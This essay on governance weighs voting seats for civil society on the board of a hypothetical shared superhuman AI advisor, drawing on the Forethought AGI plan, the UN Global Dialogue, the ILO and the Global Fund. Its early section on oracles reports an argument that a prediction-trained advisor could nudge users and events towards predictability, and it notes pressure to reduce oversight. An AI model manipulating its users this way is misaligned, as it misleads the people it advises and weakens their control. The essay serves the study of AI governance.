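# Seats for civil society and other non-state groups in governing a shared superhuman AI advisor

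## What is a shared AI advisor, and who would vote on its use?

A shared AI advisor is a superhuman AI system that several countries control jointly and that answers questions instead of acting by itself. No such system exists, nor does a board to run one. The idea combines two older ones. AI researchers have long discussed systems that only answer questions as a possibly safer alternative to systems that pursue goals in the world. Governments have also shared the funding and control of new technologies before, such as communications satellites and fusion reactors.

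If countries shared an AI advisor that outperformed every human expert, a board would have to decide who may ask it what. In most international organisations, only governments vote. A few also give votes to groups such as employers, trade unions, charities or patients. A group like this with its own seat is called a non-state constituency. Its seat is a voting seat if its vote counts towards the result, and not if it can only attend or speak. The experience of older organisations partly answers whether an advisor's board should have such seats, and whether the people in them could speak for anyone whom governments leave out.

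### An AI that only answers questions

AI researchers call this kind of question-answering system an oracle. The paper *Thinking inside the box* defines it as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), an oracle might answer at a superintelligent level while pursuing no goals of its own. Oracles are attractive because a system that can't move money, write to other computers or hire anyone has fewer ways to do damage.

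*From AGI to ASI* argues that an oracle whose answers feed back into a lasting world is an agent whose only actions are text. If its developers train it purely to predict well, it scores better when the world is easier to predict. It therefore has an incentive to make events more predictable and to nudge its users towards questions with predictable answers, even if nobody intended this. The same paper describes economic pressure on developers to reduce human oversight, so a board that wanted its advisor to remain an advisor would probably have to defend that choice repeatedly.

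The case for having a board rests equally on the machine's own conduct and on what people do with its answers, which no restriction on the machine's actions can limit. Suppose the advisor could tell a finance ministry how a rival's currency will respond to a shock, or tell a laboratory which of a thousand compounds will work as a drug. Whoever gets to ask first has the advantage, and those who can't ask may never learn what they missed. Access would then resemble a scarce resource such as oil, except that the owner can copy an answer for free or keep its existence secret.

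A board in charge of such a system would have at least these matters to settle:

- Who may ask. It could be member governments only, or also universities, hospitals, companies and unions. The board would also set the terms for countries outside the membership.
- Which questions the system refuses. Weapons design is the easy case. A government that wants to know which of its citizens will organise the next strike is a harder one, since it can call the request public order.
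- Who sees the answers: the asker, all the members, or everyone. Governments will want some secrecy, because a question often gives away a plan.
- How developers train the system, including what it should advise where people disagree about values.
- When to pause it, and who may switch it back on.

None of these is purely technical. The refusal policy affects the strike organisers in ways it doesn't affect their government, and patients in a poor country outside the membership are affected by who sees the answer about the drug.

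### Two gaps in representation

If only governments vote on those matters, some people go unrepresented even though their country is a member. This is clearest for members of a persecuted minority or a banned trade union, whose government votes in their name but doesn't represent them. The problem is milder in a democracy, where the minister who instructs the delegate answers to a majority, but the advisor's board may be only a small part of what that majority votes on. Aneja and Gupta (2026) point out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that power hierarchies exist within nations as well as between them.

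Other people live in a country outside the membership or have no state, so nobody votes on their behalf at all. How many people this affects depends on the membership rules, but current AI diplomacy is not encouraging. In iAfrica's *Morocco's UN Envoy Calls for Inclusive Global AI Governance*, Omar Hilale counts 118 countries that are absent from the international forums shaping the rules for AI. Those forums don't own an advisor, so the figure is only a hint of how many countries might be missing from a board that did.

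Admitting every government is the obvious way to represent people outside the membership, since only stateless people would then lack a member country. But it could widen the gap in representation inside the membership, because every government that silences its critics would also get a vote and perhaps a right to ask questions.

### Both gaps in one plan: "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) shows how this might look, with specific percentages. It is a research note that includes a plain-English draft treaty. The proposed project goes beyond an advisor. It would build AGI (artificial general intelligence), which the note defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can, and then go on to superintelligence. The author calls the note work in progress and expects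 many of the specifics to be wrong, so the percentages matter less than the kind of arrangement they describe.

The model for governing a shared advisor is Intelsat, the international organisation that set up a communications satellite system. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) explains that Intelsat appeals as a model because the United States could have built the system alone but gave up some control for the public-relations benefits of an international body. It gave up only a little. Under Intelsat's interim rules, important matters needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total, which required at least some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which could be met without any European support.

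The AI version would have nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence with one another: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany join them because the world can't make advanced chips without them. The author leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, and leaves China out on the presumption that Washington would refuse. Both could join later. Votes follow equity, which Forethought divides like this:

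| Holder | Share of equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half of it in equal parts and half by population | Unclear: votes follow equity, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership |
| Later members, companies and individuals who buy in | 23%, on sale in stages | Only for countries |

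Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, meaning six of the nine. The founders together hold 67% of the votes, just over two-thirds, so they could settle every major question without anyone else's vote. Everyone other than the United States has 48% combined, so they can pass nothing without it.

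The check on American power therefore depends on requiring the founders' separate agreement, which lets any four of them block a major decision. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the vote. This is probably an oversight in a rough document, but it would let the United States pass a major decision over the objections of all eight co-founders by winning the votes it lacks, a little under 15% of the total, from later members. If the 23% set aside for sale is not counted, either because companies bought it or because it remains unsold, the American share rises to 52 out of 77, or about 67.5%, and the United States could make every major decision alone.

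The list of major decisions covers part of what an advisor's board would face. It includes when to deploy a model, which company builds it, limits on the document that sets out how the AI should behave, when to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone could use to run a copy), and whether a country outside the project is in good standing. The list leaves out the terms on which outsiders buy access. Presumably a simple majority would set those, so the United States would again decide. Stopping the system works differently, at least in an emergency, because the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres.

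Only countries vote. Companies and individuals may own shares and collect profits, but the board of governors consists of representatives of countries with more than 1% of the investment. Forethought's stated reason is that this makes the project more legitimate and more acceptable to governments. That seems a sound reason to keep shareholding companies off the board, since few people would want a trillion-dollar firm to buy votes on its own oversight. It does not obviously apply to trade unions or patient groups, which the plan doesn't discuss. A survey cited in the companion Forethought overview gives some support for including such groups, because people who work at international organisations saw more legitimacy in bodies that give non-state actors access. But access is much less than a vote, and the overview does not list it among the things that made an organisation look better at solving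 problems. The overview is also limited evidence, since it is an informal review that took about 20 hours.

The author concedes the main objection to the proposed membership, that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The author defends it as feasible and says the likely alternative is one nation making every decision. The arrangement is meant to be temporary, with permanent rules to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

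What people outside the membership get depends on whether their government is in good standing. To qualify, a country must not attack members or train very large models without permission (the draft sets the line at 10^27 computing operations). It then gets cheap but restricted access to the AI, trade in AI products, promises about its sovereignty and a small share of the reserved equity. If 180 countries qualified, one with 50 million people would hold roughly 0.06%, far below the 1% needed for a place on the board. A country that fails to qualify loses all AI-related trade. The members decide which countries have failed, and the people who would be affected have no part in the decision. The population-weighted shares go to countries, so a stateless person would count only if a government chose to count them.

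The plan narrows the gap inside member states only by starting with democracies. Any government that buys in and accepts the rules may join. The test for good standing concerns computing power and aggression, so a government could pass it while jailing its critics. The draft does commit each member government not to use AI to persecute people "on its own soil". But if a government broke that promise, neither the people it persecuted nor anyone acting for them would have a seat on the board from which to complain.

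### A forum where everyone speaks and nobody votes

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is at the other extreme. It is open to all 193 UN member states, as well as companies, civil society, academics and engineers. The United Nations' *FAQ* puts attendance at over 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, gives a figure of more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. It links to the same UN page, so the UN may have revised its count.

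Non-state groups co-chaired each of the four thematic discussions with a government. A speaker from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups, gave a keynote address in the high-level governmental segment (APC, 2026). The organisers received 1,532 written submissions before the meeting. Civil society sent the largest share, and more than half came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta.

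The Dialogue has nothing to decide. The United Nations says it is deliberately not a negotiating forum, so that every country can take part on an equal footing. Each session ends with a summary by the two co-chairs. The first summary, published on 8 September and discussed in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), contains 18 pages of the co-chairs' own observations. Military uses of AI are outside the mandate. According to Aneja and Gupta, the United States stayed away.

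The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, should go a step further. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that created the Dialogue, the co-chairs will try to agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance through intergovernmental consultations that take other stakeholders' contributions into account. Everyone can therefore take part in the discussions, but only governments agree on the text, even when it is non-binding.

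Those governments disagree about whether the text should include individual rights. EJIL: Talk! compared delegations' statements and found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in those of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights law. Diplomatic statements are short, so an omission proves little about policy. Still, people whose own government threatens their rights would want the subject discussed, and many governments did not raise it.

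### What civil society asked for

Civil society groups made written requests before, during and after the Geneva meeting, many of them about procedure. In April, 32 organisations signed Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a letter to the co-chairs. They asked for at least half of the speaking time for non-governmental participants, a civil society liaison to support the co-chairs, and documents seven working days in advance. They also asked for help with visas and travel, protection from reprisals, and published reports explaining how the organisers had dealt with each contribution.

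Other groups made substantive demands. The sharpest text is CIPESA's *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), which the Forum wrote with the Global South Alliance. The two coalitions have 45 and 26 member organisations respectively, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). They argue that communities in the Global South supply the labour, minerals, land and water for AI "without the voice and power" to shape it. Their demands include a moratorium on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights and a publicly owned global computing facility, possibly a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Of the civil society demands, this facility is the closest to a shared AI advisor, but the groups want it for researchers and innovators in developing countries and do not say who would vote on its use.

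After the meeting, five coalitions published a joint assessment, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They called for bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance, binding standards of public accountability, and more plenary speaking roles. They also complained that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented. This matters for any plan for non-state seats because a meeting attended by more than 1,000 non-government organisations still left out groups that those organisations thought should be there.

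The nearest thing to a request for seats concerns a different body, the new AI for Good Global Commission of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. The ITU was facing criticism over the Commission in the same week. More than thirty organisations signed ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), objecting to the apparent absence of civil society and academics from the Commission's membership and governance. The signatories wrote that organisers too often invite such groups "to observe rather than participate", and asked for a part in the Commission itself from the outset.

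None of these texts calls for a counted vote. The omission may be tactical, or it may only reflect the setting, since the Dialogue takes no votes. It does not show that the same groups would accept speaking without voting on a board that controlled something valuable. Aneja and Gupta come close to saying they would not. They want formal pathways for evidence from civil society and affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities and findings, instead of remaining an input to a process that officials control.

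### Why the ILO and the Global Fund

Neither the Forethought plan nor the Dialogue gives non-state groups a vote. The plan leaves them out, and the Dialogue includes them but has no votes. Research on AI institutions offers little on bodies in which such groups vote. The literature review *International AI Institutions*, which dates from the first wave of such proposals, covers 49 plans for new bodies. It lists the choice between consensus and simple majority among the open design questions, but not the choice of who should hold the votes. The organisations that the Forethought overview examines individually are all regular intergovernmental bodies except GAVI, the vaccine alliance.

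This combination exists elsewhere, and two cases have records long enough to study. In the International Labour Organization (ILO), employers and workers have voted alongside governments since 1919. At the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, civil society and people living with or affected by the three diseases vote on the board. Together, the two organizations do much of what an advisor's board would have to do. The ILO writes rules that governments often do not want, which resembles deciding what the advisor must refuse. The Global Fund divides limited money among countries that all need it, which resembles deciding who may ask. Neither has controlled a technology that one member could use against another, and governments may be far less willing to share votes over such a technology.

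## How do employers and workers vote in the International Labour Organization?

The ILO began in 1919 as part of the settlement after the First World War, and its founders justified it as a way to keep the peace. According to the preamble of the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919), injustice at work causes unrest "so great that the peace and harmony of the world are imperilled". The preamble also states that a country that keeps bad working conditions holds back competing countries that want to improve theirs.

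This explains why governments wanted labour treaties, but not why they gave votes to people outside government. They probably did so partly because the ILO was founded two years after the Russian Revolution, when governments had good reason to want trade unions inside an orderly process. Rules on working hours would also have been hard to apply if employers and workers had no part in writing them.

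### Four delegates, four separate votes

The International Labour Conference, the ILO's yearly assembly, adopts Conventions, which are treaties that bind the countries that ratify them, and Recommendations, which are non-binding guidance.

Each of the 187 member states sends four voting delegates: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The government appoints all four, but must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations. Delegates also bring advisers, who vote only when standing in for a delegate. This is why more than 5,700 people attended, according to the ILO's *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026), although full delegations from every member would have only 748 votes.

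Under article 4 of the ILO's Constitution, every delegate votes individually, so employer and worker delegates can vote against the government that sent them. The employers of all countries form one group and the workers another, each with its own spokespeople.

The Governing Body, the ILO's executive board, has the same proportions, with 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers. All serve for three years. The Governing Body sets the Conference's agenda and appoints the Director-General. Ten of the government seats belong to the states "of chief industrial importance", which the Governing Body identifies after an impartial committee has considered the question. The government delegates of the other countries choose the remaining 18 government members.

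The ten states of chief industrial importance each have a guaranteed seat on the Governing Body but no extra votes, so the largest economy in the world has one vote in 56. The employer and worker members don't represent countries. Employer delegates at the International Labour Conference elect the 14 employers, and worker delegates elect the 14 workers.

### What each side can pass or block

At the Conference, ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast, and adopting a Convention or Recommendation needs two-thirds. The Constitution lets the Governing Body set its own procedure, so the majority in the first row below means more than half of its members.

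| Decision, if everyone votes | Total votes | Votes needed | Government votes | Governments fall short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing Body, majority | 56 | 29 | 28 | 1 |
| Conference, ordinary decision | 748 | 375 | 374 | 1 |
| Conference, treaty | 748 | 499 | 374 | 125 |

Governments hold exactly half the votes in both the International Labour Conference and the Governing Body, and employers and workers together hold the other half. Even if all its members agree, neither half can win a contested vote without at least one vote from the other.

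Treaties are harder to pass. If all the governments vote in favour, they still need 125 other votes, equal to about two-thirds of the workers or of the employers. Neither the workers nor the employers can block a treaty alone. Even if all 187 members of one group vote against it, they need another 63 votes, because 250 votes against leave only 498 in favour, one too few. If each government's two delegates vote alike, the group needs the support of 32 governments, or about one in six.

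An advisor's board would probably look more like the Governing Body than the Conference, because it would have to meet often and decide quickly. If the board copied the ILO's proportions, its governments would need at least one vote from outside government to open the system to a new kind of user or to close it, even if they all agreed. Governments that control a powerful technology will seldom all agree, and when they split, the non-state members could decide the result.

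### How eight votes against stopped a treaty

In practice many delegates don't vote. Under the ILO Constitution, a vote is valid only if turnout reaches a quorum of half the delegates attending. According to the ILO's *Conference guide* (2025), under the standing orders (the Conference's rules of procedure), only votes for and against count towards the quorum, and the threshold is half of the attending delegates who have the right to vote. An abstention therefore has the same effect on the quorum as leaving the room.

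In June 2005, abstentions defeated a treaty on work in fishing. The vote was 288 in favour and 8 against, one short of the quorum of 297. ICSF's *A lost opportunity* (2005), a report from a group that supports small-scale fishers, describes how employers from rich and poor countries abstained, along with many governments, including those of the United States, Japan, China and India.

If one abstaining delegate had voted against the treaty, the Conference would have adopted it by 288 to 9. Opponents would have needed 145 votes against to defeat it openly, but because enough delegates abstained or were absent, it failed with only eight. ICSF, which had campaigned for the treaty, says the opponents arranged this deliberately. The vote count can't prove their motive, but it shows that the tactic works. Employers make up only about a quarter of a full Conference, so they could not have blocked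 the treaty alone.

The same dispute raised the question of whether the employers' spokesperson could speak for small-scale fishers. The spokesperson, who represented industrial fishing vessels in Ghana, argued that the treaty would not suit small-scale fishers in developing countries. But two days before the vote, representatives of small-scale fishers from Chile, India and Senegal had told a meeting in Geneva that they wanted the treaty.

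The Conference voted on the fishing treaty again two years later and adopted it by 437 votes to 2, with 22 abstentions, according to Scoop's *ILO Adopts New Labour Standards For Fishing Sector* (2007). The abstentions in the earlier vote had only delayed it. A two-year delay might matter more for an advisor's board deciding whether to pause the system than it does for a labour treaty.

### What happens when a government leaves a seat empty

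Article 4 also bars an employer delegate from voting if their government appoints no worker delegate, though the employer may still sit and speak. The same applies to a worker delegate whose government appoints no employer. The rule keeps the two groups balanced, because a government can't give one group an extra vote by leaving out the other's delegate.

The government's own two delegates can still vote, so leaving either the employer or the worker seat empty removes only the two votes it doesn't control. A government that wants to keep a hostile union leader from voting can leave the worker seat empty, but the employer delegate then loses their vote too, despite having no part in the dispute.

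This could give governments a narrow majority. If one country sent an incomplete delegation and everyone else voted, the total would fall to 746 votes, and governments would hold 374 of them. To adopt a treaty, united governments would still need 124 other votes, down from 125.

Delegates can object to a missing or improper appointment. The Credentials Committee, which has one member from each of the three groups, examines the objection. The Conference can then vote by a two-thirds majority to refuse an improperly chosen delegate. The Constitution treats a refused delegate as never appointed. If the Conference refuses a worker delegate whom a government picked for loyalty, the employer delegate from the same country therefore loses their vote too, which gives the employers' group a reason to hesitate to support the challenge.

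Employers and workers can also lose their votes if their country falls behind on its contributions. A member that owes two full years of contributions has no vote at the Conference unless two-thirds of the votes cast there are in favour of letting it vote. The Constitution makes no exception for the member's employers and workers, although they don't control the national budget.

### What governments kept for themselves

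Employers and workers have less say over money and membership. A finance committee with one government delegate from each country examines the ILO's budget before the full Conference votes on it. Any member of the United Nations can join the ILO without a vote by accepting its obligations. A state outside the United Nations needs the support of two-thirds of the delegates attending, including two-thirds of the government delegates who vote, so employers and workers can't bring in a country that governments don't want.

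Ratification is the most important protection for governments, and it lets them accept being outvoted. A government that loses a vote on a treaty must put the text before its parliament or another competent authority, normally within a year, but it doesn't have to ratify the treaty and isn't bound by it unless it does.

The board of a shared AI advisor could not always let governments opt out of its decisions. If a majority voted to publish an answer, or to let a rival laboratory ask the system a question, a government on the losing side would have to accept the result. The ILO's record shows that governments will share votes on rules they can later decline, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so for decisions that take effect at once.

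### The platform work treaty of 2026

Convention No. 193 is a recent example of the whole procedure, and it also deals with automated decisions. It covers platform work, meaning jobs people get through apps and websites, such as driving, food delivery, home care and data labelling. Many platforms treat these workers as self-employed, while software sets their pay, assigns their tasks and can lock them out of the app.

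The Governing Body put the subject on the agenda in 2023, and the Conference negotiated over two sessions. At the first, in 2025, delegates agreed to draft a binding treaty, an important win for the workers' side. CICOPA's *Is this a giant leap in the making*, an account from an international organisation of cooperatives, gives the vote as 1,480 to 1,064. The full Conference can't cast that many votes, so the figures almost certainly come from the drafting committee. Such committees normally weight their votes so that governments, employers and workers have equal strength, however many members each group sends. Governments then have a third of the voting power, compared with half in the full Conference, so employers and workers can outvote them if they agree.

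On 12 June 2026 the Conference adopted the treaty by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2026). It needed two-thirds of the 414 votes cast, or 276. The governments of China, Japan, Germany, France and South Africa voted in favour, according to Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* (2026). The United States and New Zealand voted against, and Britain and India were among those that abstained. The American delegate objected to a prescriptive treaty for a fast-changing part of the economy.

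These totals don't show how each group voted. Bot Populi's *Can the new ILO Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026), which gives the unions' side, says that most governments and employers voted in favour along with the workers, while several governments and employers abstained. The totals are consistent with this but can't confirm it. Even if no government voted against or abstained, at most 44 employers did, so the employers didn't repeat their mass abstention of 2005. Even if all 374 possible government delegates voted for the treaty, at least 32 other delegates did too, but all 32 could have been workers.

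### What workers and employers got

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) gives something to both sides in nearly every part:

| Subject | What workers gained | Where the text stops |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All platforms and all platform workers, employed or self-employed | A government may exclude "limited categories" after consulting both sides |
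| Employment status | Governments must ensure correct classification, guided mainly by the facts of the work and the pay | It doesn't list the facts that point to employment, and it allows genuine self-employment |
| Pay | Everyone gets what they are owed on time and in full; employees also get at least the minimum wage, where there is one, and compensation for expenses | For the self-employed, governments only have to consider a minimum wage |
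| Automated management | Platforms must disclose automated systems and, on request, explain and review serious decisions, with human involvement | Workers get no right to see the source code, and governments must protect commercially sensitive information |
| Losing access to the app | Platforms may not suspend or dismiss anyone on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds | What else counts as unlawful depends largely on national law |

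All platform workers also get the right to organise and bargain collectively, although employers and workers at the ILO have long disagreed about whether the right to organise includes a right to strike.

The employers' clearest success was on the minimum wage. In Chambers' *Shaping the future of work*, a member of the British employers' delegation writes that a minimum wage for "self-employed entrepreneurs" would not have worked for business. Besides arguing in the committee, employers lobbied their own governments about wording they disliked. Employers need government votes because they can't block a treaty alone.

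The rules on automated management were among the most contested. According to Bot Populi, the 2025 talks included a proposal to give workers and their representatives access to the source code behind the algorithms, which alarmed American employers so much that they urged Washington to stay in the ILO to oppose it. The final text does not include this right. *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, by MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, lawyers at a firm that advises employers, reports an objection that these rules regulated technology and so arguably fell outside the ILO's mandate. The objection failed at least in part, since platforms must now disclose their automated systems in countries that ratify the convention. A board for an AI advisor could expect the same argument over training methods, but governments would also have secrets to protect.

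Both sides described the result as a success, though some descriptions go further than the treaty's text. *Historic victory for platform workers*, a press release from the ITF, the international federation of transport unions, lists the recovery of costs among the protections that reach platform workers whatever their status, but the treaty guarantees it only to employees. Dawn reports that platforms can no longer classify workers as independent contractors to avoid their obligations, but platforms can still classify workers that way where the facts support it. Joyce (2026), who sat in the workers' group on the drafting committee, is more careful about pay in *Report on the International Labour Conference 2026*. He writes that the treaty calls on states to consider wider protection, and that no ILO Convention had done so before.

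Employers had disappointments too. In *ILO Reaches Compromise on Digital Platform Work* (2026), the World Employment Confederation, the trade body for employment agencies, calls the outcome "balanced" but regrets that the treaty does not ban charging fees to job seekers. Here an employer group wanted a stricter rule, which shows that employers don't all want the same thing.

The Conference was also supposed to adopt a Recommendation with detailed guidance, but it didn't finish one. Human Rights Watch attributes this to a lack of time, the World Employment Confederation to controversy in the negotiations, and Bot Populi to sustained delays. These explanations are compatible. The result favours employers for now, because unions wanted the Recommendation to specify how much a platform must reveal about a system's purpose and logic. Until the ILO completes it, each ratifying country will have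 to decide that itself.

### Governments complain of being left out

In *ILC114* (2026), a closing statement on behalf of its member states, the European Union supported the treaty but called the negotiating procedure "unacceptable". Employers and workers had reached an agreement between themselves and presented it to governments as already settled. The EU said that governments, which would have to ratify and implement the treaty, should have had a chance to engage with the whole text.

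This account conflicts somewhat with that of Human Rights Watch, in which workers and most governments pressed for stronger protections while employers and a few governments resisted. Both may be right about different stages. Workers and employers could have opposed each other for most of the two years and then settled late, when time was short and neither wanted to leave with nothing.

If the EU's description is fair, employers and workers wrote the compromise rather than just swinging a vote between divided governments, and governments that disliked how it came about voted for it anyway. A deal between the two groups carries weight at the ILO because their interests are opposed, so a text both can accept has already overcome most of the objections. It isn't obvious that an advisor's board would have such a pair. Patients and human rights groups might want different things from the system,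 but they don't regularly bargain with each other.

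## How do civil society and affected communities vote on the Global Fund's board?

Charities and people living with disease vote alongside governments on the Global Fund's board. Unlike the ILO's employers and workers, who bargain with each other, they have no regular opponent. In that respect, they are more like the groups that might seek seats on an AI advisor's board than the ILO's employers and workers are.

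The Fund, which began in January 2002, pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria but runs no programmes of its own. Donors, mostly governments, pledge money in rounds. Countries apply for grants, and the board approves the grants and sets the rules for dividing the money. The Developing Country NGO Delegation, which holds one of the board's votes, reports in *Key Outcomes from the 55 Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026) that the latest round had raised $12.68 billion by July 2026, against an estimated need of $18 billion.

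### A foundation with no member states

The Global Fund's bylaws (2022) define it as a non-profit foundation under Swiss law. A Swiss federal authority supervises it, and various governments recognise it as an international organisation. But no treaty created it and it has no member states, so its founders could put anyone they thought useful on the board without any parliament ratifying their choice.

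The Fund's legal form made non-state seats easier to create but wasn't strictly necessary, since the ILO gives votes to employers and workers under a treaty. The legal form also doesn't explain why donors agreed to these seats. One likely reason is that charities and patient groups were already doing much of the work the Fund wanted to pay for.

The board can amend the bylaws at any time, subject to the Swiss authority's approval. This makes it easy to add a non-state seat and, at least in principle, to remove one.

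### Twenty votes in two groups

The board has 20 voting members with one vote each, and counts their votes in two groups of ten. The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *The Global Fund Board* explains that the split is meant to put the donor group, which contributes most of the money, on equal terms with the implementer group, which runs the programmes. The last column below is based on the list of current members in the Global Fund's *Members*.

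| Seats | Voting group | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 for donors | Donor | The United States, Britain, France and Germany have one each; other donors share four |
| 1 for companies | Donor | The head of Goodbye Malaria, with an alternate from the drug maker Merck & Co. |
| 1 for private foundations | Donor | A director at the Gates Foundation |
| 7 for developing countries | Implementer | One for each of the World Health Organization's six regions, plus one more for Africa |
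| 1 for NGOs from developed countries | Implementer | An adviser at the Elizabeth Glaser Pediatric AIDS Foundation |
| 1 for NGOs from developing countries | Implementer | A manager at the Malaysian AIDS Council |
| 1 for affected communities | Implementer | A health programme lead at Global Action for Trans Equality |

The holder of the communities seat must belong to an NGO and either live with HIV or come from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria. Each constituency decides how to choose its board member.

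Eight other members have no vote, including the representatives of the World Health Organization, the UN's AIDS programme and the World Bank. In most international bodies, by contrast, charities attend without voting.

The seven developing-country members are not all government officials. The Global Fund's *Board*, which predates the change of chair in October 2026, lists a manager of health programmes at a theatre group as the Western Pacific's member and an independent consultant as Latin America's. Each member still votes on behalf of a group of countries, so "governments" in the arithmetic below is shorthand for these seven seats.

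These rules are still in force. The most recent amendment to the bylaws, in May 2022, concerned the terms of the chair and vice-chair, according to the Global Fund's *Board Leadership Term*. A Global Fund (2026) paper for the board's February meeting describes the same two groups and voting threshold.

### How affected communities gained their vote

At first the communities delegation had a seat on the board but no vote. Rivers (2004) reported in *Board Decisions Regarding Governance* from the March 2004 meeting that a growing number of board members were unhappy about this. The board had 18 votes at the time, nine in each of two groups, and it asked a committee to find a way to give the communities delegation a vote.

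Delegates discussed two ideas in the hallways. One was to add the communities to the implementer group and balance them with another donor. The other was to have three groups of seven: donor governments, recipient governments and civil society. A motion would have needed four votes in each group. Civil society would have included companies, foundations, the two NGO seats, the communities and two other members, and any four of them could have blocked a motion without any government's help. This would have given civil society more power than employers or workers have at the ILO, where neither group can block a decision alone.

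The board chose the more modest idea and gave the communities a vote on 30 June 2004, with immediate effect (Global Fund, *Voting Rights for Communities*, 2004). Rivers noted that the delegation had already been taking part in all board discussions, so the only change was that its vote now counted.

If the two-thirds rule already applied before June 2004, that one vote made it easier for civil society to block a motion. In the group of nine, six votes passed a motion and four blocked it. The two NGO members needed two governments to join them in blocking a motion, and six of the seven governments could pass one without them. In the group of ten, seven votes pass a motion and four still block it. The three civil society members (two from NGOs and one from the communities) need only one government to join them, and all seven governments must vote together to pass a motion that the three oppose.

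The board also promised donors a balancing seat once enough new money arrived, and they had it by 2011 at the latest. Because the groups vote separately, the seat gave donors no extra power over implementers, and blocking a motion within the donor group still took four votes. The seat mattered mainly as a symbol and in the rare votes that the board counts as a whole.

People from civil society have also served as vice-chair. At the March 2004 meeting the board elected Hélène Rossert, who represented NGOs from developed countries and was the first person from an NGO in either leadership post. Javier Hourcade Bellocq, who held the communities seat in 2025, became vice-chair in October 2026. The chair and vice-chair now serve in a personal capacity and don't vote, so the post doesn't give civil society a fourth vote. They can take urgent decisions together between meetings, but the chair decides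 if they disagree.

### What three votes can stop

The board tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, any voting member can call for a vote, and the motion then needs two-thirds of the members present in each group. Within the implementer group, the result depends on how many governments attend:

| Implementer members present | Votes needed | Votes that block | Can the governments present pass it alone? | Whom do the three civil society members need in order to block it? |
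|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 7 | 4 | Yes, if all seven agree | One government |
| 9 (one government absent) | 6 | 4 | Yes, if all six agree | One government |
| 8 (two governments absent) | 6 | 3 | No, they are one vote short | Nobody |

The situation in the last row is probably rare. Each member has an alternate who can vote instead, so a seat is empty only if both are absent. The board also needs at least six members from each group, a majority, to hold a valid meeting.

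The bylaws count members "present", so on a literal reading an abstention works like a vote against. Suppose all ten attend, the three civil society members oppose a motion and one government abstains. The motion gets six votes out of ten and fails. If that government's member leaves the room instead, and no alternate steps in, the motion gets six out of nine and passes. A government that sympathises with the civil society members but doesn't want to openly vote with them can therefore help them by staying and abstaining. At the ILO, abstaining and walking out have the same effect on the quorum.

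The three civil society and community members can block a motion much more easily than they can pass one. To pass a motion, they need the support of at least four governments in the implementer group and seven votes in the donor group. If all seven developing-country members and the donor group agree to remove the three members' seats, the three can't stop them, because amending the bylaws requires no higher threshold than other decisions. The Swiss authority would still have to approve the change.

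EATG's *Global Fund* reports a call for at least one more African government seat. One extra seat would make a group of eleven, in which eight votes would pass a motion and four would block it. The three civil society and community members would still need only one government to help them block a motion. With a second extra seat, they would need two.

No single country can block a decision, however much it pays. In February 2026 the board set aside $260 million for "catalytic investments", which are separate from the ordinary country allocations. It did so without the support of the United States, historically the Fund's largest donor, according to well-placed sources cited in Djoko Kamgain's *Global Fund Board’s 54th Meeting*. Under Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project, the United States could block such a decision by itself.

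### When silence counts as consent

The board can also decide without a vote. Under its no-objection procedure, a circulated proposal passes unless four members of one group object. Members who don't reply count as having taken part if they received proper notice.

Here absences no longer help the civil society members. Four objections are still needed even if half the governments ignore the message, so the three members always need a fourth person from their own group. They also have to find that person before the deadline, without a meeting.

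Proposals to refuse money are harder to stop, because a decision not to fund something stands unless four members of each group object. To stop a refusal, the three civil society members would need the support of one developing-country member and four members of the donor group. The rule makes sense for a fund that can't pay for everything, because otherwise four implementers could hold up every refusal. On an AI advisor's board, an equivalent rule would make it easier to turn down a request to use the system than to grant one.

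The choice of the Fund's Executive Director is another exception. The successful candidate normally needs two-thirds of each group. If the vote deadlocks, the board lowers the threshold in steps:

1. Two-thirds of the whole board (14 votes), with a majority in each group.
2. Two-thirds of the whole board, whatever the groups think.
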